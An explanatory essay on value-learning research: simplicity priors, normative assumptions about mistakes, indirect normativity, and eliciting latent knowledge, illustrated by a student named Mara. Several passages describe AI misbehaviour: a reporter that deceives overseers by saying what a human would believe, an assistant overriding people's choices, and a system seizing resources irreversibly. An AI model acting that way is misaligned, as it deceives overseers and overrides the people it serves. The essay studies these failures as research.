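Another unsettled choice is which possible worlds to use when comparing the person with random policies. In the case of the man who walks to a closed cafe, if the system uses its own knowledge that the cafe is closed, no policy gets him a coffee. The hypothesis that he wants coffee then earns zero bits, and the hypothesis that he wants a walk may win. A broad prior over worlds would include some in which the cafe is open, but the team worried that a simplicity prior would give most of its weight to very simple, unrealistic worlds.

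A reader questioned the need for such precise mathematics. If designers could already find bundles of preferences in a world model, they could watch which bundle becomes active when the system talks to its operator. If the system had found a better way to represent people that didn't treat them as agents, the reader expected the Agentometer to stop working too. The measure would then offer little protection against a whole-person simulation with no recognisable goal in it.

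### The cost of computing it

Nobody can calculate *K*(*U*) exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every object. A practical system would have to approximate it, for example with description length in a restricted language.

Estimating *g* is also hard, especially for capable agents. The obvious method is to try random policies and count how many do as well as the person. For Mara's exam reward, the first success takes about 170 tries on average. With 200 kinds of evening, *g* is 59 bits, and the average rises to about 6 × 10¹⁷ tries. Each try requires predicting how the whole policy would turn out, and the system must repeat the process for every candidate goal and every program that might be the user.

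A system can avoid blind sampling if the problem has a convenient structure. For example, when the reward is known, computing MEG takes only gradient steps on α, although MacDermott and colleagues warn that it may still be intractable in large problems. It also requires running other policies in the same environment, so recorded behaviour alone isn't enough. *Finding Goals in the World Model* implements its method only for an example with very small sets of goals, policies and environments.

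### Kosoy's programme since 2022

About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy reported little progress on its open problems. She had spent most of the time proving limits on how much an infra-Bayesian learner loses while learning to make simple repeated choices. She had found no new problems with the theory, and called PreDCA the most promising direction she knew for solving alignment.

Kosoy still favours a theoretical approach. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a running collection of her notes, she writes that she expects a full superintelligence to be easier to align than one confined to narrow tasks. Before trusting such a system, she would want a detailed mathematical theory whose assumptions were supported by computational experiments and by other sciences, including cognitive science and evolutionary biology. She was still recruiting for this work in February 2025, when she gauged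 interest in a mentorship programme, and in January 2026, when she invited applications to work with her at the research organisation PIBBSS.

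## Adding assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Kosoy's measure can't distinguish between Mara wanting to pass and Mara wanting to watch videos when a phone is near, because her behaviour fits both. A designer can distinguish between them by telling the learner that the phone evenings were mistakes. Armstrong calls this a normative assumption, which he defines in *Normative assumptions* as one that distinguishes between two decompositions of the same policy. It can be a changed prior, or an extra update that the learner makes when it observes something, such as Mara complaining about her own choice. The two forms are equivalent, but one may be much easier to compute.

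No observation can confirm an assumption about what counts as a mistake, so Armstrong treats the assumption as part of the definition of what a person wants. He judges it by whether people would accept the resulting definition.

### The smoker

Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment existed that worked for everyone. He may be in denial about the health risks or expect to relapse whatever he does. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour across a wide range of imagined circumstances, but he may be addicted to something he doesn't value. Steinhardt and Evans argue that standard inverse reinforcement learning would not find his true values even with data from infinitely many random scenarios.

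People choose between the two theories using what they know about addiction and about each other. An assistant with that knowledge would not offer Bob cigarettes at random moments. Steinhardt and Evans say this would not be paternalism, because the assistant would not be imposing anyone else's values on Bob. But they doubt that such knowledge is easy to write down as formal assumptions.

They discuss the general assumption that people make decisions that fit their values better when they put more effort into them, for instance by thinking longer, consulting experts or trying out the options. A learner could then predict what Bob would choose after enough reflection and treat that as what he values. But if Bob is still in denial after reflecting, the learner will still conclude that he values smoking.

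### How people read one another

The theorem that any reward fits any behaviour applies to human observers too. Yet people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share priors that go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation.

Armstrong's example in *Figuring out what Alice wants* is a poker player called Alice (not the procrastinator), who may be playing for money or may want to seduce her opponent by letting him win. We could watch how she responds to his flirting, what she tells her closest friends, and what she does after glimpsing his cards. Armstrong argues that this evidence settles the question only because we already assume so much about people. An agent could want the opponent but act in every situation exactly like someone who wants money. We ignore this possibility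 because such an agent doesn't fit our idea of a human being.

Armstrong is therefore fairly optimistic. He calls value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because designers could extract the assumptions people already use instead of deriving them from first principles. His argument shows that agreement between people needs some source other than observed behaviour, but that source may not be a set of extractable rules. One reader suggested that people understand others by simulating them, so the only assumption they share is that other people are human like them. A machine that did the same would have a simulation of Mara, but nothing in it would identify which part was her goal.

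In the part of *Normative assumptions* about answers, emotions and narratives, Armstrong tries to identify one of the rules for what counts as a mistake. People call a choice irrational when it changes for a reason that shouldn't matter. Preferring cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch is fine, but paying more for something after hearing a high random number is a bias. He then imagines a seller who either insults or compliments the buyer, first in private and then with the exchange broadcast to the world. He did not run the experiment, but he expects the price the buyer will pay to shift here too. Reacting to the public insult seems perfectly rational to him, and he places reacting to the private one somewhere between rationality and bias.

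People may classify the same shift in price as a bias or a preference depending on what caused it. Most would probably say that where Mara's phone is doesn't affect whether studying is worthwhile, so the evenings she skipped because of it were lapses. If she had skipped the same number of evenings to see friends, they might call it a preference. One reader pointed out that someone could enjoy being anchored by random numbers, and would then be paying for a pleasure like any other. We rule this out because we don't think people care about such things.

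Asking Mara to judge her own rationality doesn't get around this, because even the order of the questions can affect her answers.

### What one expression of regret changes

Regret is a natural source of labels. In Armstrong's example, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, then says she is happy if she got the sword or unhappy if she got the iPhone. If we treat her words only as behaviour, we can't infer her preference from them, because she might simply enjoy saying them. Assuming that stated regret is accurate lets us conclude that she prefers the sword.

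Even then, she could be anti-rational, always doing the opposite of what serves her goals. She would want the sword and want to lie about it, but fail at lying. If we also see her repeatedly seek the sword and then say she is pleased with it, an anti-rational explanation needs separate accounts of how she seeks gifts and how she talks about them. A simplicity prior then favours the explanation that she is rational.

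Suppose the designer assumes that Mara expresses regret 90 percent of the time after a mistake and 10 percent of the time otherwise. She says "I wish I had studied" after a phone evening and expresses no regret after an evening of studying. The table starts with equal probabilities for the five decompositions from the discussion of simplicity.

| Decomposition | Was the phone evening a mistake? | Was the study evening a mistake? | Before | After her regret | After both |
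|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam pair | Yes | No | 20% | 43% | 74% |
| Empty pair | No | No | 20% | 5% | 8% |
| Greedy pair | No | No | 20% | 5% | 8% |
| Anti-greedy pair | Yes | Yes | 20% | 43% | 8% |
| Reversed exam pair | No | Yes | 20% | 5% | 1% |

Without the assumption about regret, all five pairs would stay at 20 percent however long the learner watched. Her regret alone leaves the exam pair and the anti-greedy pair equally probable. The evening without regret makes the exam pair more probable, because under the anti-greedy pair everything she does is a mistake.

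Regret also counts against the goal of watching videos whenever the phone is near, which scored almost 200 times higher than the exam reward under Kosoy's measure with a uniform baseline. If Mara expresses regret after all four phone evenings, and each expression is independent evidence, the odds shift by a factor of about 6,600 in favour of the exam. But if she is only telling her tutor what diligent students are supposed to say, four expressions of regret provide little more evidence than one.

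Armstrong has the same worry about context. Someone given a present by a beloved but formal relative may hide her disappointment. A designer could list the circumstances in which regret counts, but a complicated list would lose much of the benefit of the simplicity prior. Armstrong suggests asking people which expressions of regret are genuine, though he recognises that their answers can also be misleading or biased. A database of statements labelled as lies has the same problem, because the labels are also human statements. One reader imagined a person with "hyperregret disorder", who regrets every choice. A learner that trusted her regret would move toward the anti-greedy pair.

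Armstrong's sword example is an illustration and isn't based on data. Knox (2023) recommends regret as a better model of human preference, but defines it as how far a stretch of behaviour falls short of the best possible. A learner needs a reward function to calculate that shortfall, so regret in this sense is a different kind of evidence from Mara's remark.

Labelling the phone evenings as mistakes also gives an assistant a reason to prevent them. Under the exam reward, Mara earns 16 points out of 20, and an assistant that took over her choices could earn all 20. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant maximising the inferred reward gains by overriding anyone who is not fully rational, if doing so does not itself reduce the reward. Their framework does not yet include self-determination, so an evening when Mara is forced to study counts the same as one when she chooses to. A designer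 who wants the assistant to respect her choices has to add that as a further assumption.

### Partly specified goals and corrections

A designer may know part of the goal and leave the learner to fill in the rest. *Goal completion* describes how this might work for a rocket that starts at rest, 36 squares from a space station. The designer gives the learner the penalty of 1 point for each turn before docking, but not the penalty of 10 for accelerating or braking by 2, which makes the passengers uncomfortable. With only the first penalty, the learner calculates that the rocket should dock in 9 turns. The human pilots take 12 and never change speed by more than 1 per turn.

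The learner then looks for a missing feature that would explain the difference, such as a penalty for changing speed by 2. As *Goal completion* points out, a feature that records every place where the pilots depart from the plan would explain it perfectly. Adding this feature recreates the greedy reward, so the designer has to supply a short list of plausible features or a prior over them.

The part the designer specifies determines what the learner treats as noise. If the designer prices a human life at $5.8 million, the learner can dismiss choices that imply a slightly higher or lower price instead of fitting a new price to them. A designer could also fix the value of studying at 1 point wherever Mara's phone is, and let the learner infer what she would give up for an evening with friends. The learner would then treat the evenings she spends on her phone as lapses, even if the designer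 was wrong about the value of studying to her.

Corrections such as "don't do this" can add information too. In every demonstration, the person implicitly rejects the other actions they could have taken. Explicit corrections usually concern actions that the learner might plausibly take and that would be much worse than the other likely choices. Nobody warns a driver against going at 79.99 km/h instead of 80, because the difference is trivial, or against crashing into the White House, because the driver is unlikely to do it. The learner can therefore look for features that separate the forbidden actions from the demonstrated ones.

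Unusual cases also help. Accelerating by 3 kills some of the passengers, but ordinary flights can't show how much worse this is than accelerating by 2, because the pilots do neither. A flight carrying urgently needed medical supplies might show it, if the pilots accept discomfort but not deaths.

### Two programs for one poker hand

A learner could also look at how someone reaches a decision. In Alice's poker game, she holds two kings, and the shared cards are a 7, two 10s, a queen and a king. Her opponent can beat her only if he holds the other two 10s, which is 1 of his 990 possible hands, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call or fold, and either choice ends the hand. She calls. Armstrong and Mindermann give two short programs that could have produced this choice. The 20 percent in the table is only an illustration.

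| | Alice wants money | Alice wants her opponent |
|---|---|---|
| What the program uses to estimate her chance of winning | Her cards and the shared cards | Her opponent's behaviour |
| Estimate | 99.9% | 20% |
| Rule | Call if the estimate is above 50% | Call if the estimate is below 50% |
| Choice | Call | Call |

In this hand, the two programs have opposite goals, and each chooses sensibly given its estimate. We can tell them apart by reading their code, but not from the call alone. They would also behave differently in some other hands, such as one where the opponent looked nervous and the program whose goal is for him to win would fold. Examining a program's internals matters more when two decompositions agree on every action, because it provides evidence that the theorem about behaviour leaves out.

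This works only if someone knows what the variables mean. Both programs store their estimate in a variable named for Alice's chance of winning. If the number in the right-hand column were really her opponent's chance of winning, the same rule would make her call when he was likely to lose, and she would be playing for money. A brain has no equivalent of the helpful variable names a programmer can choose.

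Armstrong's answer is to test what internal variables predict. If a pattern in Alice's brain lets an observer predict how strong her opponent's hand is, the pattern probably represents something about that hand. The pattern has to be fairly simple, because a sufficiently complicated one can be constructed to match almost anything.

If Mara's brain compared studying with videos and rated videos higher whenever her phone was near, that would suggest a preference, while picking up the phone without any comparison would suggest a lapse. But this still assumes that comparisons reveal what people want and reflexes don't. Armstrong accepts that assumption and says he sees reflexes as embodying no values, though people's attitudes to their own reflexes do count.

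### Armstrong's research agenda

Armstrong's agenda combines these kinds of evidence into a single utility function. The notes to the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describe it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The AI system does most of the inferring, but people have to supply the right assumptions, definitions and method for combining preferences.

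The basic unit is a partial preference, a comparison between two situations in a person's own mental model, such as being rich and being poor. Each preference is weighted by its strength. The system would find these preferences by asking short hypothetical questions that disturb the person's thinking as little as possible. It would then work out what the concepts in them refer to, extend the preferences to new situations and add them up by weight.

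People also have preferences about their preferences, and these adjust the weights. Suppose that when Mara's phone is near, her wish to watch videos has a weight of 12 and her wish to study a weight of 10. She also wishes her phone had less hold over her. If that wish halves the weight of the videos to 6, studying has the greater weight. Armstrong would keep the wish for videos at the reduced weight. He is very reluctant to discard any partial preference, because he fears that a process that starts discarding them might have no clear stopping point.

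He chose a utility function as the procedure's output because it is easier to transfer between agents and situations than other representations of goals, and less likely to change when a system modifies itself. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple invented agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences. Working through this example made him suspect there was a cleaner way to combine the preferences.

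A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* objected that the assumptions people use to interpret each other are as hard to identify as their preferences. Armstrong agreed that extracting the assumptions is no easier, but didn't think it was impossible. He also saw an advantage in starting with them, because the same assumptions would work for anyone, unlike what is learned about one person's values.

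The commenter also worried that a system that copies someone's mental models might copy her mistakes about engineering. The system would also need a way to tell her preferences from other people's, since her brain contains both when she imagines what someone else wants. Armstrong answered the first concern with the example of a drowning person, where someone's wish to help could apply to whatever method works, including technology she has never heard of. He conceded that the use of neuroscience was, for now, mostly at the "science fiction superpowers" end of the spectrum. The commenter still said this approach to value learning seemed the most promising.

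### Could larger models replace the hand-designed parts?

In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Charlie Steiner sympathises with the agenda but thinks it relies too much on parts designed by hand. He compares it to early image recognition, where researchers spent years designing features and reasoning steps that people could understand, then got better results from much larger models with almost no hand-designed features. He suspects that value learning could also leave more of the details to a large model.

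He doesn't think that training such a model only to predict people would be enough, because prediction favours more detailed descriptions than the ones people use to express their values. The choice of description affects how a value extends to new situations. At present, someone who wants to stay healthy and someone who wants to preserve her organs as they are might make the same choices. If technology allowed people to become cyborgs, the first might agree to become one while the second might refuse.

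Steiner concludes that information about which description to use has to come from people, even if designers build it into the training method. His example is dropout, a training technique that helps image classifiers handle new pictures. It works because researchers know that the boundaries between categories are usually smooth in a certain sense.

A commenter replied that machine learning needs better generalisation anyway, and that the human contribution could be simple. The system could list every reasonable way to extend what it has learned, construct cases where these disagree, and ask people about them until few possibilities remain. It could ask Mara, for example, whether she would like someone to lock her phone away during exam week. Steiner answered that people give poor and contradictory answers about situations far from their experience, such as what an AI system should do with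 the distant future. This objection is weaker for Mara's phone, because the problem is familiar to her.

Language models give some reason to leave more to learning. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that these models seem to learn the meaning of many evaluative words, such as "helpful" and "honest", by imitating human text, without hand-written definitions. But they consider language models alone to be poor models of people, and suggest using the models' knowledge of words inside a more structured model of how people decide.

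### Inferring values from other values

People also care about many things they never have occasion to act on, so their behaviour gives no direct evidence of those values. Most people would hate to find a scorpion in their bedroom, for example, but few have ever had to show it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that an AI system can infer such values from more basic ones, such as health. People make inferences like this all the time, even about strangers.

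In his main example, a woman named Miriam values a flu vaccination because she values not having the flu. He calculates the value of an outcome *o* as

V(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*ᵢ).

Here *r*(*o*) is the outcome's value in itself, and each Impact term is how much the outcome changes the expected value of another outcome *x*ᵢ, according to the person's beliefs. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she believes that vaccination lowers her risk from 10 percent to 4 percent. If she gets nothing else out of it, the vaccination is worth 6. If she believed she was immune, it would be worth nothing.

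De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning usually loses this structure. A learner that sees Miriam get vaccinated may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It could then fail to infer that she would welcome some other protection against the flu.

His method could help with Mara too. If passing is worth 100 to her and she believes an evening of study raises her chance of passing by 2 percentage points, that evening is worth 2. If videos are worth 1, watching them looks like a mistake. But a learner could also fit the phone evenings by setting *r* for videos at 3 whenever the phone is near. The formula allows this, so the designer still needs an assumption about which things people value for their own sake.

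The formula also uses the person's beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who smokes only because he wrongly thinks it hardly affects his health, and leaves open whether an AI system should help him smoke. Under Armstrong's agenda, the system would look for the goals behind a desire that rests on a false belief. If a woman wants to date a particular person only because she wrongly expects it to make her happy and respected, the system would keep happiness and respect as her preferences and steer her away from that person.

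### Is a utility function the right thing to look for?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether people have the kind of goal that most of these methods try to infer. A reward that depends only on the current situation and action can't easily represent keeping a promise, which depends on what someone said earlier. A utility function over whole histories can, but without limits on its form, it can also give the highest score to exactly what the person did, as the greedy reward does.

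Either kind of function assigns a single number to each option, which implies that people can always compare their values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where you risk severe poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom. You may find neither better, yet not consider them equally good. If you considered them equally good, a small improvement to either would make you prefer it. A learner designed to infer a utility function would have to treat this hesitation as indifference or noise.

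One proposal is to model a decision in stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by standards such as health, beauty or helpfulness, then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can and chooses accordingly. The model can leave some comparisons open and record why she preferred one option to another, whereas Armstrong's weighted sum always has to set an exchange rate between the standards.

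Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest a general assumption called resource rationality, which treats apparent irrationality as a sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. It gives more weight to choices made after longer deliberation. They think this may avoid the problem that makes simplicity priors fail. Armstrong and Mindermann are more doubtful about a related idea, which explains biases as the best use of limited computation in the environments where people evolved. They think it would be extremely hard to apply, and they reject its assumption that people's goals are roughly evolution's goals.

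For Mara, resource rationality would count against the reversed exam pair, since if she wanted to fail, she could save effort by not studying. It would also count against the empty pair if studying is tiring, because someone who wants nothing has no reason to make the effort. But it would not rule out the greedy pair, in which she is rewarded for each thing she does and needs hardly any thought to choose it.

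## Keeping the simulation: questioning it or reading a goal out of it

A simulation that predicts Mara well in unfamiliar situations also predicts what she would say if someone asked her what she wants. So a designer could stop trying to build a goal component into the model. The learner would simulate her in any amount of detail, and the designer would then get the goal by asking the simulated Mara or by finding the parts of the model that function as a goal.

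### Letting the simulated person decide

Asking Mara about an evening on her phone doesn't settle much, because she may be wrong about herself. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) proposes giving her all the time and help she needs before she answers. The proposal is a precise version of an approach that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, in which the designer specifies a procedure for working out what is good and lets the procedure determine the answer.

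The proposal combines *H*, a mathematical description of one person's brain, with *T*, an idealised computer with unlimited speed and memory. The person described by *H* can run any program on *T*. She might use it to create pleasant surroundings, copy herself, or simulate other people to work with. When she has reflected for as long as she wants, she returns a number, *U*, and the AI system's only goal is to make *U* as large as possible.

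*U* takes no input from the real world, but the simulated people can use *T* to work out what an AI system does there, and return a high number if they approve. A system that understands this has a reason to act in ways they would approve of. They could even reward it for replacing itself with a better-designed system. Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* gives a simpler version, in which the utility of a world is how good he would judge it to be after idealised reflection.

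The definition of *U* is exact even if nobody runs the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares *U* to the number of primes below a gigantic number, which is easy to define and very hard to calculate. The AI system would reason about *U* much as people can. For example, anyone who understands the definition can guess that a thoughtful person would give a low number to a world full of torture.

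If *H* describes Mara, nobody needs to separate her goal from her planner. The evenings she spent on her phone were mistakes if she would call them mistakes after centuries of thought. One normative assumption, that her final verdict is correct, replaces all the rules about phones and regret. Steinhardt and Evans considered a milder version for Bob the smoker, and the same weakness remains. If Bob would still be in denial after centuries of thought, *U* will favour cigarettes.

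Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precisely specified goal to meet a "not terrible" standard, meaning that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI. In his summary of the idea, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, he adds that nobody would want to run an AI system with these values, but that a precise proposal at least leads people to raise precise objections.

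### Finding the person

The definition needs a way to get *H* from data. A designer could record a great deal of brain imaging and define *H* as the simplest program that reproduces it. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already identified the problem that if the universe follows simple laws, the simplest program may describe the whole universe and then point to the person in it.

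Suppose, for illustration, that a standalone simulation of Mara takes a million bits, while the laws and starting conditions of the universe take 10,000 and her location takes another 1,000. A program that simulates the universe and locates her in it is then shorter by 989,000 bits. It reproduces her brain scans perfectly, but it contains no separate Mara that a designer could connect to *T*.

The simplest program might also contain someone running a simulation of Mara's world. With enough computing power, that simulator could predict the designer's experiment and alter its result, and the designer might never notice. PreDCA faces a similar problem with impostors.

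A designer who builds the brain model by hand avoids the search but has to decide what to include. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out. But a person who has never been hungry may have less sympathy for those who are. Every simplification therefore affects the ethical conclusions. The designer would even have to decide whether the simulated Mara has a phone.

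### Centuries of reflection

Small changes in a person's values can add up over a long reflection. If each simulated year brings a 0.1 percent chance of a harmful change that nobody corrects, the chance of avoiding every such change is 90 percent over a century and 37 percent over a thousand years. Colleagues inside the simulation could correct some of these changes, but those who began as copies of Mara would share many of her blind spots.

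Readers of the summary described several ways this could happen. A person with unlimited power over her surroundings could create ideal company and never consider the question. Her early choices about those surroundings could change her character and so all her later choices. Or she could conclude that selfishness is justified and have the AI system serve the simulated people instead of the biological ones. One commenter added that a person who discovers she exists only in a hypothetical may change her mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

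The proposal also has practical hazards, such as the simulated person starting a program that never finishes. A rule that stops any program after a million years of running time would prevent this, but it would also stop the extremely long calculations that the proposal is meant to allow.

*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano formalised a way of handing the problem to simulated people without saying how they would solve it. It recommends instead identifying the human decision procedure through neuroscience and then idealising it by its own standards. That brings back the difficulty of separating a person's standards from her errors. Christiano defends the handover on practical grounds, arguing that people facing a possible catastrophe should spend their effort on surviving and leave the philosophy to someone "on a more relaxed schedule".

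### The cost of an answer nobody has computed

An AI system doesn't have to compute *U* exactly, but it may need a lot of computing power to learn anything useful about it. Until it does, it has no known reason to protect people. Some readers worried that it would seize whatever resources it could to work out its goal, and do irreversible damage before learning that the goal forbids this. Others thought that a system clever enough to take over the world to pursue *U* would also be clever enough to do it without destroying anything.

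One commenter questioned whether the system could reason about *U* as people do. Suppose the designer gives it only a cryptographic hash of the brain scans, a short code that identifies the scans but is practically impossible to reverse. *U* is then defined by a search through every possible set of scans for one that matches the hash. This determines *U* as exactly as before, and we can still guess that *U* is low for a world full of torture. But the system can't infer this from the definition, because it can't recover the scans. Someone replied that the system could ask people or borrow their models of each other. The commenter answered that borrowing those models would first require a usable model of a human. Asking seemed no better, because it was unclear what the system could ask, or how people could answer without a formal definition of "torture".

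### A reporter that answers questions

In later work, Christiano starts with an existing predictor and looks for a way to find out what information it contains. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and the system chooses a plan whose forecast looks good to people. Some plans let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor must represent the theft in some way to forecast the picture, but people looking at the forecast see only a diamond.

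The proposed remedy is a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Designers train it on scenes that people understand completely and hope its answers will stay honest on harder ones.

Two different reporters do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" finds the variables that represent the diamond and puts their values into words. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer, which differs from the translator's only when the person would be fooled.

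The same could happen with a simulation of Mara. Suppose her tutor labels webcam recordings, and on some evenings she holds her phone behind an open textbook. A human simulator would report that she is studying, because her tutor would think so. If some of the tutor's labels are wrong in this way, training actively favours the human simulator, because it penalises the direct translator for correct answers. Christiano and colleagues estimate that a reporter that needs 10,000 examples can tolerate only an error rate well below 1 in 10,000.

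Better data help only up to a point. Designers could have the person who planned a deception label the scene, because she knows what an observer would miss, but a reporter could match her labels by simulating a more careful observer who checks for every trick a human might think of. AI assistants could teach the labellers more science, but the predictor may learn things by gradient descent that no feasible amount of science would uncover. And if people adopted whatever model of the world predicts best, that model might contain nothing they recognised as a diamond.

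### Five penalties

Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for a penalty that would make training prefer the direct translator even when both reporters fit the data. They tested each idea by trying to describe a possible predictor for which it fails. In these examples, the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each depends on certain others.

They first considered favouring the simpler reporter. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only rules that connect the predictor's variables to human concepts. But the length of those rules depends on the predictor. Suppose a model of human reasoning takes a million bits and the translator needs rules for 1,000 concepts. At 200 bits a rule, the translator takes 200,000 bits and is simpler. If a larger predictor represents the world in less familiar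 terms, and each rule takes 2,000 bits, the human simulator is shorter by a million bits. A simplicity prior would then favour the human simulator, which tells people what they already believe.

A penalty on computing time has a similar limit, since a translator may have to read a huge number of variables in a large predictor. But the translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning, whereas the human simulator has to work out the scene again. If the training questions were hard enough, this might make the translator faster than the simulator. Christiano and colleagues had no way to guarantee such questions but thought the idea was worth pursuing.

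Another penalty applies to reporters that wait for the predicted video. The predictor computes that a thief takes the diamond before it computes what the camera shows, so an honest reporter could answer sooner. But suppose the thief first disables the camera so well that nobody will ever notice, and will steal the diamond only if he can do so undetected. The predictor can then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether he will take it. A dishonest reporter that stops as soon as the predictor has computed what people will believe finishes before the honest one.

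They also considered penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A human simulator would work with many because it needs only the video, whereas a translator depends on exactly how one predictor represents things. But the human simulator can avoid the penalty by memorising a description of its own predictor and giving nonsense answers whenever it finds a different one. That description takes few bits if the predictor is simple, and even a very large predictor can be simple, like a simulation of atoms that all obey the same laws.

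The last penalty is for inconsistent answers. For example, a thief might tamper with the camera in two almost identical scenes, but visibly in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene would look suspicious. But a dishonest reporter could learn to give answers that pass any consistency test a person can apply. It is unclear whether this takes more computation than telling the truth, though they thought some consistency check might give the translator a large advantage.

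Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work whatever form the predictor took, so they rejected a proposal if they could find one plausible way for it to fail. They did not claim that these counterexamples describe how real networks work, and the penalties could still be useful in practice. Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that the worst-case problem has a solution.

### Using a reporter without asking what people want

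Even with a perfect reporter of this kind, we might not learn whether Mara wants to pass. Christiano and colleagues restrict it to questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether a person is alive or whether the figure on camera is an actor. They deliberately set aside the complexity and incoherence of human values.

To get from such facts to a goal, they rework indirect normativity as a chain of delegation. Mara considers the people she might be tomorrow, depending on what her AI system does today. The reporter tells her which of them have eaten, and whether each really is the person she appears to be. Mara chooses the one whose judgement she trusts most, and the system predicts whom that person would choose in turn. After many steps, the system picks the action that the last delegate likes best. Mara never has to judge anything beyond tomorrow, and no simulated person has to spend centuries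 alone with a computer.

Errors can still accumulate along the chain. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already run it when they make daily choices that shape who they become. They also have someone other than the people living in a future judge it, so the system has no incentive to make its future users easy to please.

Subtle manipulation is harder to prevent. Suppose a company shows Mara a skillfully chosen ten-second advert, and five years later she decides to devote her life to making paperclips. No single day in between looks wrong. But today's Mara wouldn't care which of many adverts she saw, and after almost any other advert she would have thought the paperclip plan was bad. The system could therefore go by what Mara would conclude after most of those adverts.

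This averaging can also go wrong. If people stay sane only in one particular mixture of air, and slowly lose their judgement in all others, most of the possible Maras will have lost theirs, so the system would need a reason to favour the conditions people are used to. It would also need to answer questions about events that didn't happen, which may be a separate unsolved problem.

### Reporters for language models

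Experiments since 2021 have tested parts of this problem on language models. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched a model's internal activity for a signal of truth without using any human labels. For a statement with probability *p*₊ and its negation with probability *p*₋, they minimised

(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

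The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second discourages answering 50 percent to everything. Because no human supplies the answers, the method doesn't directly reward copying human mistakes.

However, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe for almost any yes-or-no feature, not just truth, can satisfy the formula. When they added the opinion of a character named Alice to each text, the method often found a probe for Alice's opinion instead of one for truth. This is close to the failure that Christiano and colleagues had described, since such a probe tracks a person's belief.

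Results were better when researchers had some trustworthy labels. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on the truthful cases often recovered the right answer when Bob was present. The best method closed 89 percent of the performance gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 percent on questions harder than those it was trained on. However, the researchers had created the errors themselves and knew the right answers, none of which were beyond human understanding.

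Karvonen and colleagues (2025) built something closer to a general reporter in *Activation Oracles*. They trained language models to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary language. These models could recover facts that the other model had acquired in fine-tuning and that did not appear in its prompt. But Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* that earlier methods of this type could pass their usual tests without any access to the other model's internals. The descriptions often reflected the describing model's own knowledge. A reporter for Mara could similarly give a plausible account of students in general without reading anything from the simulation.

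These experiments let researchers measure the choice between reporters. They don't rule out the worst-case counterexamples, involving predictors that model things their evaluators can't check.

### The pointers problem

The designer could also look for the goal itself instead of asking questions. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI researcher John Wentworth argues that what people value depends on variables in their own models of the world. Mara cares about understanding her subject, and "understanding" is a variable she uses to explain what happens when she reads and answers questions. She doesn't see it directly, nor is it a particular arrangement of atoms. An AI system with a different model has to find something in its own model that corresponds to her variable.

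A person's goal may not exactly match anything in the system's model. If Mara wants her dead grandmother to be proud of her, and the model contains no living grandmother, a designer has to decide what would count as satisfying the wish. Making the model more accurate doesn't settle this, since an accurate model wouldn't contain a living grandmother either.

Wentworth hopes that such cases are unusual. Under his natural abstraction hypothesis, most details of a thing have no effect far away from it, and a small summary contains nearly all of those that do. For example, the temperature and pressure of a gas matter much more to a distant observer than the motions of its molecules. If many kinds of learner settle on the same summaries, an accurate model of the world will contain most human concepts, and the designer only has to find them.

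Sotala had similarly suggested that a given task and kind of data may have one best organisation, which any good learner would discover. A reader pointed out that this requires the same organisation to be best for brain cells and digital computers, and evolution to have brought the brain close to it. Concepts such as sharing may depend partly on inherited tendencies that a machine would lack.

Wanting is a plausible candidate for a shared concept because it summarises a lot of behaviour across distant times and places. Mara's wish to pass, for example, affects her evenings, her bus journeys and the books she borrows. But Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that forecasts society from principles about the spread of ideas, without reference to anyone's preferences. They worry even more about models whose parts don't correspond neatly to any human concept.

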